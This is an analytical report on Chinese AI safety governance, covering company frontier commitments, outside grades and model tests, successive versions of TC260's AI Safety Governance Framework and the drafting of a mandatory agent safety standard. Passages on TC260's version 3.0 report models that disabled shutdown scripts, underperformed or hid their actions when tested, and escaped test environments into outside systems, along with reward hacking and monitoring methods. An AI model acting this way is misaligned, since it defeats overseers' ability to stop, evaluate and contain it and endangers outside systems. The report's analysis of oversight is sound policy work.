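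There is less evidence on the other firms. Alibaba divides safety between its Qwen model team and the group's security team, and the Future of Life Institute says it discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. Tencent helped draft the AIIA's guide to deploying the OpenClaw agent safely. MiniMax accepted the Seoul stopping rule, the strictest promise available to it, but there is little public evidence that it has put the rule into practice.

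### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's Summer 2026 index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff collected public documents and survey replies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the three Chinese companies beside the highest- and lowest-rated Western ones.

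| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ | F |
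| Overall, Winter 2025 | D | D- | D | C+ | Not rated |

All three Chinese companies do best on current harms, which include harmful output, privacy and watermarking. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta in this category. All three do worst on risk assessment and existential safety, which cover the dangers that the AIIA commitments leave out. Z.ai got an F for risk assessment even though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had praised it six months earlier for sharing more about how it assesses risk. Describing its process evidently earned Z.ai little credit without results.

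The grades depend heavily on judgement. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed, and the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is not meaningful. Z.ai answered the survey while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, which may have lowered their grades for practices they never described. The panel includes Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher featured among the leaders on CnAISDA's website, and it put the French company Mistral last, which makes a Western bias against Chinese firms less likely.

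Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment, so companies get some credit in the index for rules the state imposed on them. DeepSeek's F predates its December policy and is probably now too harsh.

### CAICT's model tests

CAICT has tested the signatories' models itself. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises a July 2025 round of tests on 15 models that write code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low, and one in its safest category, "controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes what appear to be the same tests and reports their main conclusion, that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for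 cyberattacks.

CAICT anonymised most of its results, which protects the companies from the pressure the tests could have created. But eleven of the fifteen models were at medium or high risk, and only six models came from Zhipu and DeepSeek. The rest were Alibaba's, so at least five of the eleven must have been too.

Other results are hard to interpret. CAICT reports that attempts to trick one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 into harmful answers raised its rate of harmful output by 200%, which could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. That concern is closer to the regulator's traditional interest in the content of model output than to frontier risk. Ant is also a signatory with its own AI models, which makes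 it an awkward partner for testing a competitor's model.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark. According to Concordia AI, the new version has a frontier safety section that tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This fills much of the gap that CAICT had left in the AIIA commitments' red-teaming clause. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects a bad result can decline to register, so the published scores may make the industry look safer than it is. CAICT is also grading members of the alliance it leads, and it works under a ministry that wants those firms to grow. Yet it has reported that most of the coding models it tested were inadequately protected, which counts somewhat in its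 favour.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform measures risk more regularly. It tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and gives them a risk index in each of four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that Concordia built the platform because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and one-off outside studies do not show change over time. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that risk had risen sharply over the previous year in all four areas.

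In its more mixed report of May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This would make sense if developers were putting more effort into refusals, which users and regulators can see, than into how agents behave unsupervised. In August, Concordia announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

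The August figures came from version 2.0 of the platform, which Concordia launched on 19 July, so changes to the tests could explain part of the jump. A rise across 15 international developers also does not necessarily reflect what developers in China did. Concordia's independence is less clear than it was. By the end of November it had assessed a model on commission from DeepSeek and written a framework with Z.ai's staff. This work gives it access that few outsiders have, but also a reason to stay on good terms with companies it measures.

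### Why so little is public

Some observers think Chinese companies treat safety mainly as a duty to the state. The Standard describes a system that relies on legal obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. A company in such a system answers to its regulator and may see little point in also publishing its own safety policy. The Future of Life Institute calls a strategy of deferring completely to the government on highly advanced AI "complete passivity".

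The grades fit this explanation well, because the Chinese firms do best on the kinds of harm that their regulator has policed longest. But compliance can only produce the safety work that the rules require. According to SemiAnalysis, as reported by the Indian Express, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish risks according to a model's capabilities. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar, says in an interview quoted by ChinAI that the rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

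Alternatively, the companies may do more safety work than they publish. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, points out that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Their technical papers nevertheless describe agents that exploited network access allowed by their test environments, and some that crashed internal infrastructure. Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June on reward hacking, in which a model maximises its score without doing the task as intended, and concluded that developers cannot simply patch it away. Engineers who write such papers are clearly observing dangerous behaviour and thinking about it, but this falls short of testing whether a model is safe to release.

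The state also influences what companies publish. Z.ai published a ledger of vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3, and claimed that all of them were already public. It later removed the ledger and announced that future findings would go through state vulnerability databases. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities but not to the public. Colville finds no Chinese paper that discloses an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside party's systems. That may be because no such incident has happened, or because no company has chosen to disclose one.

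A shortage of computing power may explain part of the gap. Lawfare contributors reported that almost every AI researcher they met in China complained of too little access to the advanced chips needed to train and run models. Thorough safety testing also uses computing power, especially when testers run agents many times to find the worst they can do, and a company short of chips might well prioritize training. This could explain missing test results but not missing frameworks, because writing down a threshold requires staff time and some willingness to be held to it, but very little computing power.

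Secrecy probably explains more of the missing test results than the chip shortage does, since several firms publish papers that could only have come from internal testing. The sense that safety is the government's business better explains the missing frameworks. Neither explanation easily accounts for DeepSeek's policy. On SemiAnalysis's reading, no binding Chinese rule required the policy, and DeepSeek had never promised one at Seoul. DeepSeek may have wanted to reassure foreign customers, or to show that an open-weight developer can set limits before anyone imposes them. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. DeepSeek's policy is consistent with that view because it defends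 open release while setting conditions on it.

### The Western signatories' record

The other Seoul signatories have a better but incomplete record on publication. METR's list had twelve companies in December 2025, against twenty signatories, so at least eight signatories, three Chinese and at least five others, had published nothing that METR counted. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still telling Mistral, which signed at Seoul in 2024, to publish a full framework.

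Publishing a framework has not guaranteed good conduct either. Elon Musk's xAI has a framework with numerical thresholds, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach of them to a decision about release. It gave xAI an F overall, below Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause if they approached a red line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have published no frameworks that they could weaken in this way.

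The leading American companies are well ahead of Chinese developers in disclosing incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of security incidents involving their own agents, although, as Colville notes, no comprehensive federal law required them to. These reports were embarrassing, and they make American models look more dangerous than Chinese models for which nobody has published anything comparable. A fair public record would require Chinese companies to disclose their own incidents, but at present they would do so without legal protection or much encouragement from Beijing.

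## TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and catastrophic risk

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework lists AI risks with suggested countermeasures. It covers weapons misuse and loss of control, which the AIIA commitments barely address. TC260 wrote it for ministries, developers and users across China rather than for one company's models, so despite its name it is not a frontier safety framework.

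### A roadmap without legal force

Companies are not legally required to follow TC260's framework. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes version 3.0 as a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does.

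They have some evidence for this. Four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading. But labelling is close to the regulator's traditional interest in online content, so quick progress there is weak evidence that the passages on weapons or loss of control will become standards as quickly. The mandatory standard on agent safety that China has begun drafting will be a better test.

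The drafters are close to the regulator, the CAC, which guided all three versions. Its emergency response centre organised the work on 2.0, and Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. For 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Research and the CAC's data and technology centre. The framework is therefore a fairly good guide to what the regulator's experts worry about, but it doesn't show what the regulator will do first.

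Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations meetings a week later. TC260 launched version 3.0 at the 2026 cybersecurity week, in Jinan on 14 September. When reporters asked the Foreign Ministry the next day about American warnings that AI could threaten humanity, its spokesperson cited the new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Officials now also use the document to show foreigners that China takes these dangers seriously, which is a reason to check whether concrete measures support its more dramatic passages.

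### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Geopolitechs notes that this version already covered the risk that malicious actors might gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and, as an extreme scenario, the risk that AI might develop self-awareness beyond human control. The framework listed these two frontier risks among many others, including biased training data, job losses and the electricity use of data centres.

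Self-awareness was an unhelpful way to describe loss of control. A model can disable its own off switch without being conscious, and researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so a developer could do little with the warning.

Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, had more to say about how the dangers arise. TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It said extremists might get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. One proposed countermeasure was to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of the training material. This is sensible, but it doesn't address retrieval, because a model trained on clean data can still look up a dangerous document and explain it.

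A new appendix on trustworthy AI addressed loss of control, stating that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the version's most important updates.

Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warned that defects in a base model can spread to everything other developers build on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious models. Its only countermeasure was to strengthen assessment of how such defects spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. This might catch an accidental defect, but it would not hinder a criminal who removes a model's safeguards.

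Neither Geopolitechs nor Sheehan and Singer list AI-enabled cyberattacks among the main changes in version 2.0 of the framework, but a year later the framework addressed them near the front.

### Version 3.0 on loss of control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) attributes the update, in its preface, to AI's progress from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people should be alert to the possibility that its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

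This is close to the concern behind Western thresholds for automated AI research, and it is striking that a standards committee put it in a preface. But TC260 offers no way to measure the acceleration. Even Anthropic's loosely worded threshold was definite enough for the company to announce that it had met it, whereas TC260's warning is too vague for any Chinese developer to do the same.

TC260 calls for people to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks in the framework's opening statement of principles. It sets no date for this, and the same sentence makes innovation and development the first priority. The first of the five numbered principles adds that risks to national security, the public interest, and human survival and development require timely measures.

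Experts had already suggested what such norms might contain. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive weapons fields, cross-border early warnings, and emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Concordia AI thought the report could influence the CAC but noted that the conference's official summaries of its main sessions hardly mentioned AI. TC260 may have drawn its phrase partly from this work, in which case it adopted the report's aim but not its protocols.

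The fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, is more practical. TC260 identifies agents that behave uncontrollably as a prominent risk and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Most of these measures would help the authorities notice and contain a system that is already running. The principle does not address whether a developer should have trained or released it.

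The most concrete passage is about models that depart from expected behaviour. To complete a task, TC260 writes, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse users' instructions. A text box gives cases from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on.
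- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

TC260 names no developer, but the last case resembles the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which The Standard attributes to escaped OpenAI agents.

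Testers can look for these, unlike self-awareness. TC260 lists them as inherent flaws of models, alongside hallucination, but places AI's escape from human control among the "derivative" risks, its category for wider effects on society. It therefore treats loss of control partly as a present engineering fault and partly as a more distant danger, and a standards committee knows how to deal with only the former.

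The cases also undermine the framework's remedies. A one-click control is of little use against a model that has disabled the shutdown script. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. CAICT's January 2026 report describes possible solutions from Western researchers, such as misleading a model about whether it is being trained, tested or used, disguising a test for hidden abilities as a routine task, and monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its answers. A committee could write any of these into a test standard, although none is yet reliable enough to solve the problem.

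### Closed and open models

TC260 criticises both closed and open releases of AI models. The developer of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, using opaque rules that outsiders have difficulty auditing and users cannot adjust. These mechanisms may also assess the context of a request poorly. With an open model, others can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

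The first criticism applies mainly to American companies and the second mainly to Chinese ones, so including both may be partly diplomatic. Both are fair, however, because METR's review of Anthropic contains redactions and Z.ai has no control over modified copies of GLM-5.3. The point about repairs also goes further than the warnings in version 2.0. It is an argument for testing an open model without external filters before release, as DeepSeek's policy has since required for some models.

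According to Wen, version 3.0 also calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem. TC260 does not argue in its list of risks that any model is too dangerous to release openly.

### Cyberattack and weapons

Version 3.0 has a separate subsection on cyberattacks, which lists three risks. First, AI lets people without technical skill launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Second, it weakens defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code, because automated attacks can change their tactics. Third, an agent with a legitimate task may attack another system without being instructed to, which in serious cases could cause a large incident without warning.

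The last of these combines loss of control with a cyberattack. Screening users for bad intentions would not prevent it, since the user in TC260's scenario has none. The regulator evidently shares the concern. On 1 September, two weeks before the release, senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems, The Standard reports.

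Chinese concern about cyberattacks is partly about foreign models. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that month that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Safety duties for Chinese developers would not reduce that threat, and officials who worry about it might want Chinese models to get better at finding software flaws.

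Weapons misuse seems to have been less prominent in the 2026 update, version 3.0. Wen does not mention it in his account of the changes. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews, in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, finds that 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, along with many that American documents omit, from threats to state ideology to the loss of cultural diversity. The article describes no new safeguard against weapons misuse. Version 2.0 remains the better guide to TC260's thinking on weapons misuse.

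### The appendix on agents

The longest appendix of 3.0 covers managing the risks of agents. As OhmyNews summarises it, an organisation should give each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it should revoke its credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this with how a company manages staff, from hiring them and delegating authority to approving important decisions and collecting their keys when they leave.

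Companies can follow the appendix more easily than the passages on catastrophe because they already know how to restrict an account or log an approval. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies had also issued a policy that identified "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and required developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

Controls such as restricted permissions and unique identities limit the damage from an agent that makes mistakes or that an attacker has hijacked. They are less dependable against the models described in TC260's text box, which took permissions nobody had given them. Restricting permissions would still make it harder for a model to do this, and a unique identity would help investigators find out which agent was responsible.

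### How the grading works

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 introduced only the idea of grading AI systems, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 2.0 added a method for grading risks by application scenario, the system's level of intelligence, and scale of use. The method has five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it to their field.

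Version 3.0 keeps the three factors. OhmyNews lists the five levels as new in 3.0, but SESEC had already found them in 2.0. The change seems to be mostly in emphasis. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster CNR, says the new version puts more weight on grading, matching measures to the level of risk, and making the framework practical.

Suppose a Chinese grid company is considering AI agents for part of its network. The levels in this table are illustrative, since the energy regulator would have to define them for its sector.

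| What the agent does | Scenario | Level of intelligence | Scale | Plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand for engineers | Advice on critical infrastructure | Makes predictions but takes no action | One town | Low or moderate |
| Plans how to reroute power; an engineer approves each step | Operation of critical infrastructure | Plans several steps ahead | One city | Considerable |
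| Reroutes power and disconnects areas by itself | Direct control of critical infrastructure | Plans and acts without approval | A province | Major or extremely serious |

The same model could power all three agents. The risk increases because the company gives the model more authority over more people's electricity. The grading captures this well and also suggests how to reduce the risk. If the company restored the engineer's approval or confined the agent to one city, the third system would move towards the second.

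The company would then apply the controls in the appendix on agents. Each agent would have a unique identity, so the company's logs would show which one had opened a circuit breaker. Limited permissions would let the agent reroute power but not change the settings that protect equipment from overload. An engineer would have to approve any order that might cut off a hospital. The company should also guard against the agent weaknesses that TC260 lists, such as stolen credentials, misunderstood instructions, false data from a connected tool, or a corrupted memory of how much current a line can carry.

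The method works less well for the model itself. Two of the three factors describe how people use a system, and a model that has just finished training has no users. A developer who publishes the weights can't know whether people will use the model to forecast electricity demand or to attack the grid, and will never have full figures on how many do either. The remaining factor, level of intelligence, is a property of the model, but it alone would have to account for every dangerous ability. Capability thresholds avoid this problem because a developer can test a model against them before anyone has decided how to use it.

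### What a threshold-based framework would add

METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework, written from the point of view of a hypothetical developer, that real developers could adapt. It is available in simplified Chinese. The risks it covers are cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are similar to TC260's list of catastrophic risks. But METR's sample also has a method for determining when a risk has become unacceptable, and it links that judgement to safeguards and to the people responsible for them.

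TC260's framework lacks measurable triggers of this kind. The names of its five levels do not define where "considerable" ends and "major" begins, so two companies could honestly grade the same grid agent differently. A sector regulator could fix this for the grid fairly easily, for example by barring an agent from acting alone when more than a set number of households could be affected. A model's tendency to deceive would be much harder to quantify, though a regulator could still specify a test and a maximum failure rate.

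The drafters have thought more about who should do the testing. Li Yangchun, whose academy helped write version 3.0, told the state broadcaster that the system combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. On paper, this is stronger outside scrutiny than most Western frameworks provide. However, Li described no specific test for a dangerous capability and no passing score. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted in the same report that China still needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrail tests would help against weapons misuse, but none of the three would show what a model can do once someone has removed its guardrails.

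The principles of version 3.0 also lack a stopping rule. TC260 says that risks to human survival require timely measures, but it does not say that a developer must suspend training or withhold a model, or who would order it to. The state broadcaster's and Wen's accounts of the framework don't mention such a rule either. Under version 2.0, developers should exclude data relevant to biological weapons from training, but that would be of little use to a developer whose model had already helped novices towards such a weapon.

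A stopping rule might need a law as well as a standard. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an existential risk, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Concordia AI reports that he wants this to follow a comprehensive AI law, and that he acknowledges Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether one is needed. The CAC can already refuse to approve a public chatbot, but that power may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

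The framework has advantages over a company's policy. It covers firms that have never signed a commitment, and it addresses hospitals, factories and power companies that use other people's models. TC260 could add thresholds in a later standard without rewriting the framework, perhaps by requiring firms to stop when a risk reaches the "extremely serious" level.

### CAICT's lower ranking of loss of control

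On 24 November 2025, ten weeks after version 2.0 of TC260's framework, CAICT published a report on AI safety that gave loss of control a lower priority than TC260's language might suggest. The report ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | Risks, as Concordia AI summarises them |
|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely risks that already appear in current systems |
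| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries: less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence: very severe, but unlikely in the near term, with immature technology |
| Low | Possible examples include applications still at an experimental stage and threats of limited scope |

A customer-service chatbot that leaks data therefore ranks above the loss of human control over AI. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, but its method gives too little weight to disasters that have not happened yet. It lowers a risk's priority when the technology is immature, even though developers can most easily prepare before the technology matures. A small probability can also justify a great deal of work if the possible harm is large enough.

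CAICT's testing had followed similar priorities. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination. The November report also omitted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This surprised Concordia AI, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance.

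The two organisations may disagree less than their documents suggest. CAICT was ranking the risk from a future general intelligence, while TC260's cases in 3.0 concern existing models. CAICT also wrote its report eight months before the Hugging Face intrusion. By CAICT's own method, evidence that current models resist shutdown and break into outside systems should raise the estimated likelihood of losing control, and therefore the priority of that risk. CAICT had already moved closer to TC260's position by February 2026, when it included loss of control and deception in its new benchmark.

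CAICT's industrial remit may also have influenced the ranking, since a company trying to sell AI to a bank has more immediate reasons to worry about leaks than about a model escaping. CAICT's view of the risk may help explain why the July 2025 revision dropped the promise to assess "uncontrollable elements", although CAICT published the ranking four months after the revision.

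## How practice becomes a Chinese national standard, and the drafts under way

TC260's framework describes loss of control and weapons misuse, but developers don't have to act on it. A safety practice binds a developer only if it is in a document that a regulator or customer can enforce. China has four main kinds of these documents, from standards that an association publishes on its own authority to mandatory national standards.

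### From group standard to mandatory standard

| Document | Who proposes it | Who drafts it | Public comment | Time needed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard | An association or alliance | Its members | The association decides | No fixed period | Voluntary, but a buyer can require it |
| TC260 practice guide | TC260's secretariat | Institutes and companies it recruits | Two weeks in a recent case | Often a few months | None by itself, but a regulator can rely on it |
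| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Anyone can suggest one; a technical committee takes it to the SAC | A working group of the committee | Usually at least 60 days | Roughly one to two years | Voluntary unless a rule or contract refers to it |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | A ministry or regulator | A committee or team the ministry chooses | Usually at least 60 days | 18 months for the agent standard, plus approval | Legally binding |

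An association can publish a group standard without state approval. The China Software Industry Association (2025) published one on the safe behaviour of AI agents, *智能体行为安全要求*, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect the same day. The AIIA already works on industry standards for agents, according to Concordia AI, so it could probably turn its commitments into a group standard too. The drafters would have to replace phrases such as "appropriate safety measures" with requirements that a tester can check.

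TC260's secretariat can issue practice guides quickly because they are not national standards. It allowed only two weeks, from 29 July to 12 August 2026, for comments on a guide to how agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Standard Practice* (2026).

The SAC must approve a project for a recommended national standard before drafting officially begins. It approves projects in batches, and its fifth batch of 2026 assigned 299 projects to technical committees, 264 of them for new standards (国家标准委, 2026). The committee then drafts the text, collects comments and holds a vote, and the SAC publishes the result.

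A mandatory standard needs a government department to take responsibility for it. China's Standardization Law forbids companies to sell or provide products and services that do not meet a mandatory standard, so the department in effect sets a condition for entering the market.

A practice can skip some of the four stages. A regulator can propose a mandatory standard without waiting for a recommended one, as the CAC has done for agents.

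### Two precedents

In 2019 the AIIA published a self-discipline pledge for the AI industry. Some of its themes later appeared in the CAC's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, and on deepfakes, in force from January 2023. The overlap is weak evidence that the pledge caused the rules, because many AI ethics documents of the time promised fairness and transparency, and the CAC had its own reasons to regulate what people see online. It is therefore also weak evidence that the 2024 commitments will become law.

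TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services are a clearer case. TC260 issued them as a technical document in February 2024, and a draft national standard followed on 17 May. The SAC published the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect that November, 21 months after the technical document was issued.

The February document included a passage on long-term risks, from deception and self-modification to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The May draft did not specify these risks, according to Ng in *AI Policy in China*, a talk from later that year. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) summarises the draft as covering data filtering, intellectual property, personal information and harmful output.

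Ng thought it was not yet clear how the final standard would treat frontier risks. Mentioning them without tests would have changed little, and the lack of tests may be why the drafters left them out. A company can show an assessor that it filtered its training data, but not that it has paid attention to self-replication. Supporters of a frontier-risk clause will probably need to propose a workable test.

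### TC260's working group on AI safety

TC260 announced its AI working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026, and the group first met on 31 March. Until then a group on emerging technologies, which also dealt with subjects such as quantum computing, had done most of TC260's work on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the chair, has four vice-chairs:

- Zhang Zhen, of the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT
- Wei Kai, of CAICT
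- Sheng Xiaobao, of the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute
- Hou Yuanwei, of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

Wei, from CAICT, is the most direct link to the AIIA commitments, which CAICT drafted. The other three come from organisations that work on cybersecurity or policing, and may know more about hackers and software flaws than about models that deceive their developers.

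On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- the security of human-like AI services
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information.

A standard on guardrails could cover requests for help with weapons, and one on agents could cover loss of control, but none of the priorities is about measuring dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI reports that at the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries explore ways to recognise each other's evaluation results. But the agenda in SESEC (2026) lists more immediate subjects, including government use of large models, training data, the detection of AI-generated content and the protection of minors. It also includes a standard for AI services that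 write code, which could be a good place for tests of whether models help with cyberattacks, because many coding models did badly in CAICT's tests.

The AI Safety Standards System, TC260's list of the standards it plans to write, dates from January 2025. Concordia AI, which has since joined WG9, thought in the spring that revising the list might be one of the group's first tasks. A new edition would be a better guide to WG9's intentions than a speech, because it would show whether a standard on dangerous capabilities is planned.

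### The agent policy of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy on agents, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The policy directs developers to guard against "loss of operational control", which it lists alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. This suggests the three bodies were probably thinking more of an agent that performs the wrong operations because of a fault or an attack than of one that permanently escapes human control. The policy also requires work on detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour, which would be useful in either case.

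The policy divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make on its own. An AI travel agent on a phone, for instance, might search for flights on its own, ask before paying, and leave any loan agreement to the user. Users must be able to find out what the agent decided and have the final say.

The requirements depend on where people use the agent. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-discipline. It also supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security.

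A later national plan may make agent standards harder to avoid. According to Zhao Jingwu's Legal Daily commentary *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), the Central Cyberspace Commission's plan for 2026–2030 calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models, and human-like services. Filing gave TC260's generative AI tests their practical force. If agents must also be filed, a standard could affect developers before it is formally binding.

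### The mandatory standard on agent safety

The CAC had proposed a mandatory standard for agents by WG9's first meeting. The SAC approved the project about three months later, on 27 June 2026. It put the CAC in charge, entrusted the work to TC260, and named China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT as drafters (国家标准委, 2026). China Mobile, which leads the drafting, is one of the original AIIA signatories.

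The order's other 28 projects include standards for heated tobacco, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The agent standard has the longest timetable, at 18 months, and is the only one with a planned English version. The order lists no international standard as the basis for the agent standard. If the drafters keep to the timetable, they will finish in late December 2027, so the standard is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

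A regulation can take effect well before the standard that supports it. The rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, but WG9's leaders do not expect approval of the matching mandatory standard until April 2027, according to SESEC.

The proposed agent standard covers agents on phones, computers and wearable devices, or in the cloud, that can use tools to carry out tasks. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, from design to maintenance. SESEC lists the main technical provisions:

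- identity, system permissions and the use of tools
- the collection and use of data, and protection of inputs and outputs
- human intervention in high-risk operations
- logs and continuous monitoring
- blocking of abnormal behaviour, and emergency shutdown.

Of the provisions in the drafts now under way, those on human intervention and emergency shutdown come closest to addressing loss of control. Their value will depend on how they are tested. A tester could simply confirm that a product has a stop function, but a better test would give the agent a long task, order it to stop halfway, and check whether it stops. Only a test of the agent's behaviour would catch models like those described in TC260's framework, which disabled their own shutdown scripts. According to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (人民邮电报, 2026), the drafters at least intend to turn broad red lines into testable technical requirements.

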